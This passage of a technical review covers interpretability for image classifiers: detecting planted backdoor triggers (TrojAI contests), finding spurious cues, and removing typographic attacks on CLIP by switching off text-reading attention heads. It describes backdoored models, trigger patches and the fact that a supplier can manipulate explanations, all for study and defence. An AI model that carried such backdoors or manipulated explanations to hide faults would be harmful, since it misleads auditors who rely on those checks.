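Planted faults are usually stronger than natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that training creates an especially strong link between a trigger and its label, so finding a backdoor may be much easier than real debugging. Researchers also choose triggers that people can recognise, and each planted fault has a single correct answer, unlike a natural fault that comes from a mixture of weak cues.

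The best direct comparison comes from backdoor-detection contests held by TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), almost half of the models in each contest had a backdoor, and the detectors received a few clean examples with each model. The detectors only had to decide whether a model had a backdoor, which is easier than naming the trigger. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues say that the most successful approach, especially for larger models, was to reconstruct the trigger by searching for it.

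In one contest, evaluators searched clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that would change a sign's label. In the backdoored models, they found some patches that worked more than 80% of the time. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most of them looked like the trigger. After the evaluators excluded patches that produced the same label as a trigger, the clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. They concluded that natural weaknesses are less severe than planted triggers, which almost always work.

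Natural weaknesses may also confuse detectors. In nine image and text contests, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In several contests, these models had often received stronger adversarial training than the other clean ones. Reese and colleagues haven't established whether the flagged models contained real weaknesses or were just unusual.

They also propose a way to measure a natural fault. For pictures of one class, it compares the error rate p among n pictures that have some attribute with the error rate p′ among n′ pictures that lack it:

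score = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p\* is the error rate across all the pictures. Suppose a classifier of aerial photographs mislabels 30 of 100 military bases with a football pitch, perhaps as schools, and 10 of 100 without one. Then p\* is 0.2 and the score is 0.20 / 0.057, or about 3.5, which is unlikely to be chance. A model's overall score is the highest one over all classes and attributes. This maximum must be interpreted carefully, because a sound model tested on 1,000 combinations would exceed 3 about once by chance. The method also requires labels for each attribute, so it can only measure faults that someone already suspects.

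Planted faults are in one respect harder to find than accidental ones, because an auditor can guess that a wolf classifier might use snow, but nobody would guess that a fork means "cicada". People couldn't identify the style triggers, which worked at least 82% of the time, but they could identify the natural objects, which worked less than half as often. Whether a person can recognise and name the cue seems to matter more than how strongly the network relies on it. If so, good results on tags and patches are weak evidence that the tools would reveal a reliance on blur, lighting or scanner noise.

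Newer tests come closer to natural faults. Li and colleagues built 130 detectors in which they can adjust how strongly each one relies on its planted cue. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses seven ImageNet classes in which earlier researchers had reported spurious cues, such as graffiti for "freight car". Its tool consistently found the cue among the network's internal features. As in the tests with planted faults, though, the researchers knew each cue in advance, and they chose a picture that contained it. The test also covers only faults that people had already been able to find.

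### Would simpler methods do as well?

An auditor with labelled pictures can sort, inspect and count the network's errors. Tong and Kagal's results favour this over heatmaps and concept tests. Adebayo and colleagues report that a large 2021 study by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen found that heatmaps helped people no more than showing them the most similar training pictures. Casper and colleagues largely accept this objection for any tool that explains existing pictures. If a picture containing the fault is already in the dataset, checking how the network labels it may work as well as a heatmap or better.

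They reply that many faults do not appear in any available picture. If no test image contains a smiley face, neither an error count nor a heatmap can show how a smiley face affects the classifier, but image synthesis might. The same problem arises when a natural cue has no exceptions in the data. If every fox photograph has a date stamp and no badger photograph does, a classifier can rely on the stamp without making any errors that would expose it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) introduces BEE, a tool that identifies and names spurious cues directly from a classifier's weights, even if the training and validation pictures contain no counterexamples. The cues it found also affected other modern networks, sometimes reducing accuracy on the tested ImageNet class by up to 95%.

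The reply is convincing for tools that create new images or read the weights, but not for heatmaps. It also depends on whether the auditor has the training data. For the patch backdoors, Casper and colleagues altered one in every 3,000 training pictures, or roughly 400 of ImageNet's 1.2 million. Someone with the training data could find hundreds of pictures with the same smiley face and the label "bullfrog", perhaps more easily than they could reconstruct the face from the weights.

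Many organisations use models from outside suppliers and never see the training data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Interpretation tools have their clearest advantage in this setting, but the supplier may be the attacker, and anyone who controls a model can manipulate the explanations these tools produce. An auditor who doesn't trust the supplier should test any suspected trigger on real pictures, and shouldn't take an explanation that reveals no fault as proof that the model is safe.

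## Repairing a fault and checking the repair

Once tests on real pictures have confirmed a fault, a developer can retrain the classifier, switch off part of it, or change the pictures before they are classified. Typographic attacks on CLIP are the clearest case in which interpretation led directly to a repair. Studies of neurons showed that CLIP reads words in pictures, and researchers then traced the path by which those words affect the output and blocked it.

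### Finding the heads that carry text

CLIP's vision transformers represent a picture as a set of tokens, one for each patch, plus an extra one called the class token. Each attention head adds a weighted mix of information from all the tokens to the class token. After the last layer, CLIP compares the class token with the captions. A word written in the picture can therefore change the label only if attention heads carry information about it to the class token.

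In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for the layers where the models process written words. They pasted wrong words onto ImageNet pictures and trained a linear classifier at each layer to name the word from the class token. Accuracy was poor in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer of every model. Information about the object built up more gradually.

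To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of its attention to the picture went to the text:

score = attention on text patches / attention on all patches

If a head gives the text patches a total weight of 0.6, the other patches 0.2 and the class token itself 0.2, its score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

A head can attend to text without affecting the label, so the researchers also tested each head's effect. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they set each head's contribution to the class token to zero in turn and kept it off if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when ordinary accuracy would have fallen by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. This switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and between 24 and 29 in each of the four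 larger ones.

In a further test, the researchers left the heads on and shifted the heads' attention between the patches and the class token. Less attention to the patches weakened the attacks, and more attention strengthened them. This is good evidence that these heads transmit the misleading words as well as attend to them.

### What the repair gains

The researchers tested five models on pictures from ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with misleading words typed onto them. The repair raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points. The model that gained the most went from 46.7% to 68.8% and lost 0.7 points on ordinary pictures. Accuracy also rose by 9.4 to 31.1 points on three sets of attacks written on sticky notes. The researchers had not used these sets to choose the heads.

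They also repaired a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, misleading text cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the repair brought it back to 81.4%.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, using a separate program to find and blur the text in each ImageNet-100 picture. Blurring gave higher accuracy than the repair on all five models, including 79.6% instead of 68.8% on the model above. It adds a step for every picture and presumably fails when the program misses the text, while switching off heads adds no work once the model is in use. The repair shows that knowledge of a network's internals can be useful, but a developer who only wants the best accuracy should try blurring first.

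### A dictionary for each head

Attention shows which parts of an image a head draws on, but not what information it passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) tried to identify that information in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. The network splits each head's output into its own dictionary of features, then uses the features from all the heads in a layer to predict the layer's combined output. Because each feature belongs to a single head, they could see which heads mainly represent text. They did this for the last fifth of each model's layers.

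They used two scores to pick out these heads. One is the clarity score, which is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the pictures that activate a feature most. The score is high for a Siamese cat feature, because the pictures look alike, and low for a text feature, which may respond to a book cover, a shop sign and a watermark that have little else in common.

The text attribution score measures how much a feature depends on text that the researchers have added along one side of a picture. The support that patch j gives the feature is:

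support = aⱼ · (gⱼ − b)

Here aⱼ is the head's attention to the patch, gⱼ is how well the patch's content matches the feature, and b is the average match, weighted by attention. The researchers set negative values to zero, average the support over the text patches and over the other patches, and compute:

score = text average / (text average + average elsewhere)

Suppose a head attends to three patches, with attention of 0.5 on a word, 0.3 on a cat and 0.2 on some sky. If their matches are 4, 3 and 0, then b is 2.9. The word's support is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, the cat's is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the sky's is zero. The average support outside the text is 0.015, so the score is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.015), or 0.97.

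Each head's score is the average over its features. The researchers select heads whose clarity is at least one standard deviation below their layer's average, or whose text attribution is far enough above the layer's average. They then shift all of the class token's attention in these heads from the patches to the class token itself, so the heads can no longer bring in information from the image.

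A gated version does this only when a head is unusually active. It measures the size φ of the head's contribution to the class token and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for pictures without text. The head is suppressed if:

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

With μ = 2.0, σ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the gate suppresses a head that contributes 2.8 but not one that contributes 2.3.

### Results for the November and July methods

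Liu and colleagues had already published a version in July 2026 that needs no trained dictionary. It computes text attribution for random directions in each head's output, using 16 directions per dimension. Most of these directions match no feature well, but a head's output has few enough dimensions that some come close to a text feature. The search uses 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute per model.

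The table gives average accuracy for five CLIP models. RTA-100 has 1,000 attacked pictures, while Disentangling and PAINT have fewer than 200 each. For the last column, the researchers used an image editor to add words to ImageNet pictures in forms such as neon signs, speech bubbles and watermarks.

| Repair | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Varied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
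| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Hufe and colleagues, re-run | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| November, clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| November, text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| November, clarity, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| November, text attribution, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
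| July | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

The July tests started from a higher accuracy on Disentangling (51.3%), so gains are easier to compare than final accuracies. Averaged over the four attacked sets, the gain was 20.8 points for the July method, 20.4 for text attribution and 21.3 for clarity. The trained dictionary therefore did little to improve the defence. Liu and colleagues also found that ranking heads by their gradients, without a dictionary, predicted each head's effect at least as well as text attribution did. The dictionary is more useful for the clarity score, which doesn't need class labels or pictures with added text.

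The largest single gain was 46.9 points, on Disentangling. The largest drop in ordinary accuracy was 3.3 points, in the biggest model with heads chosen by clarity, and gating reduced that drop to 0.4 points. The paper's summary reports a drop of up to 1%, which is true of the average over the five models but not of every model.

A control showed that the choice of heads matters. The researchers switched off 20 random sets of heads in each model. The average effect on attacked ImageNet pictures ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. The heads chosen by clarity beat the best random set in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. The random sets also did much more damage on ordinary pictures, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

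The repair has had little effect on chatbots that accept images. The July method improved answers about attacked pictures by 1.0 to 1.7 points for versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and by at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5. In a November control experiment, randomly chosen heads worked about as well as the selected ones, except on the hardest questions. Chatbots use the patch tokens as well as a summary of the picture, so text can affect the answer through more paths.

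### When a model needs to read

Switching off the heads that read text also makes a model worse at reading. When Hufe and colleagues tested their models on matching pictures of words to a list of possible answers, switching off these heads lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 percentage points. One model fell from 65.8% to 35.5% when the list was short. They recommend the repaired models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

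The November study did not measure this loss. Gating is unlikely to prevent it, since useful text should activate the heads just as misleading text does. The researchers got a similar ranking of heads when they replaced real words with scrambled letters. The heads seem to detect the shapes of writing, so they cannot distinguish a false label from a true one.

Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on the task. Suppose 1% of a shop's product photographs contain misleading text and 20% contain a label that helps to identify the product. If the repair adds 20 points of accuracy on the misleading pictures and removes 10 on the labelled ones, overall accuracy changes by 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8 points, so the shop would do better with the original model. A system that looks for weapons in photographs might still need the repair, because an attacker will choose pictures on which the system fails.

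### Ways to remove a spurious cue

Heads that process text have a fairly separate function, but a network may mix a cue such as gender or background with the evidence it should use. Most repairs for spurious cues therefore involve some retraining. The hair-colour classifier trained on very few blond men illustrates how these repairs differ.

The most direct repair is to collect more pictures of blond men, much as Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses. If that isn't possible, a method called Group DRO gives the existing ones more influence. It multiplies the loss L of each group by a weight w that grows when the group does badly:

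total loss = Σ w_g L_g, summed over all groups g

Suppose the loss is 0.1 for each of 98 images of blond women and 2.0 for each of two images of blond men. The average loss over all 100 images is 0.138, of which the men contribute 0.04. If the women's average loss is weighted by 0.25 and the men's by 0.75, the total is 1.525, of which the men contribute 1.5.

Retraining only the last layer takes less computation. The developer keeps the network's features and refits the final weights on equal numbers of pictures from each group. This assumes that the network already represents hair colour well but gives gender too much weight.

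A developer can also penalise wrong heatmaps. A person marks the regions that should not matter, and training adds a penalty when the heatmap highlights them. This suits a copyright tag in a corner but not gender. A related method penalises a direction v inside the network, found in much the same way as a concept in TCAV:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ(∇h · v)²

The term ∇h · v measures how sensitive the class score is to the cue, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A quicker option is to remove the part of the activations along v, but this can also remove useful evidence in the same direction.

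Bender and colleagues instead create the pictures missing from the training data. Their 2025 method edits a picture until the classifier changes its answer, then asks a "teacher" whether the correct answer has changed too. If the edit turns a blond woman into a blond man and the classifier now answers "not blond", the teacher rejects the new answer. The method then adds the edited picture to the training data as "blond" and retrains the classifier. The teacher has to recognize blond hair but doesn't have to suspect that the classifier relies on gender.

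### Which repairs work

In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods in nine tests, using pictures of coloured squares, celebrities, tumour tissue and ovarian follicles. They did not test heatmap penalties. Most tests had 800 training pictures, with only eight from each rare group. The table averages the nine results, with each group of pictures counting equally. It covers only the case where the methods that need cue labels had correct ones.

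| Repair | Labelling needed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64.7% |
| Retraining the last layer | Cue labels for a small balanced set | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Cue labels for all training pictures | 71.3% |
| Removing the cue's direction | Cue labels for a representative sample | 75.2% |
| Penalising the cue's direction | Cue labels for a representative sample | 78.9% |
| Generating counterexamples | A judgement on each edited picture | 84.1% |

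Generating counterexamples came first in six of the nine tests, but unlike the other methods, it had help from a model trained on unbiased data. The program made four edits of each training and validation picture, about 4,000 edits in most tests, and this model judged them all. A developer who already had such a model could use it in place of the faulty one. Otherwise people would have to judge the edits, and Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the simple squares. Bender also helped to develop the method, so a comparison by an independent team would be valuable.

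Retraining the last layer probably did worse in this study than it would in normal use. The method's developers recommend using fresh pictures, but the study reused training pictures that the network had mostly memorised, which left little to correct. On the follicles, where it had 93 pictures from each group, it reached 82.7%, compared with 83.9% for counterexamples. It is therefore a good first choice for anyone with about a hundred examples from every group, because it is quick and has few settings to tune.

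The other four methods cannot be used if the cue appears with the label in every picture. Counterexamples still worked in that situation, but they depend on a good editing program. On tumour tissue, the chosen program raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three others left it unchanged or lowered it.

No repair method worked in every test. In one of the two tumour tests, where only one group was rare, neither counterexamples nor the penalty improved average accuracy, but retraining the last layer raised it from 75.4% to 81.8%. Wrong cue labels also reduced accuracy. When the researchers got the labels by grouping heatmaps with SpRAy, the penalty lowered the follicle classifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

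### Small perturbations

The standard defence against small perturbations is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks its own pictures and teaches the network the correct labels for the results. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise:

average over the training pictures of max ℓ(g_w(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The program approximates the maximum with a repeated gradient attack. Ten attack steps make training require roughly eleven times as much computation, and accuracy on ordinary images usually falls. The protection applies mainly to the kind and size of change used in training, so a network trained against faint noise may still misclassify an image with an adversarial sticker in it.

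Interpretation does not yet seem to offer a comparable defence. Nobody has shown that reducing superposition directly protects a real classifier, and detectors based on a network's internals leave the classifier itself as vulnerable as before.

The repair for typographic attacks worked because a few attention heads carry most of the information about text, and an object classifier can do without them. A faint perturbation can instead change hundreds of features slightly. The network needs many of those features to classify ordinary pictures, so switching them all off would remove useful evidence as well as the effect of the attack.

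### Checking the repair

The developer should first repeat the test that exposed the original fault, using pictures that were not used to choose the repair. The developer should also use a different measure from the one the repair was designed to improve. A network penalised for its sensitivity to a gender direction will score well on a concept test along that direction, but it may still detect gender in another way. A better test is to change the person's gender in matched pictures and count how often the label changes.

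The developer should next test the repaired model on new variants of the fault. For a typographic attack, these include other words, handwriting, sizes, positions and degrees of contrast. One of the models that Hufe and colleagues repaired gained 20.3 points on typed words but only 10.0 on one set of sticky notes. They did not test attackers who adapt to the repair, because text attacks don't provide a gradient to follow. An attacker could still try hundreds of words and styles and keep whichever works best, so the developer should do the same. After removing a spurious cue, the developer should also check whether the classifier now relies on a different one.

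The developer should also check accuracy on each group separately. In the tumour test where counterexamples left average accuracy at 75.4%, accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender usually had only two validation pictures from each rare group. With two pictures, a group's score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice between repairs was partly luck.

The developer should check ordinary accuracy on more than the pictures used to tune the repair. The typographic repair lowered one model's accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet-100, but by 1.2 on photographs of food and 1.7 on aircraft. A test of object recognition would also miss the loss of the model's ability to read text, so the developer should list everything the system uses the model for and test each use separately.
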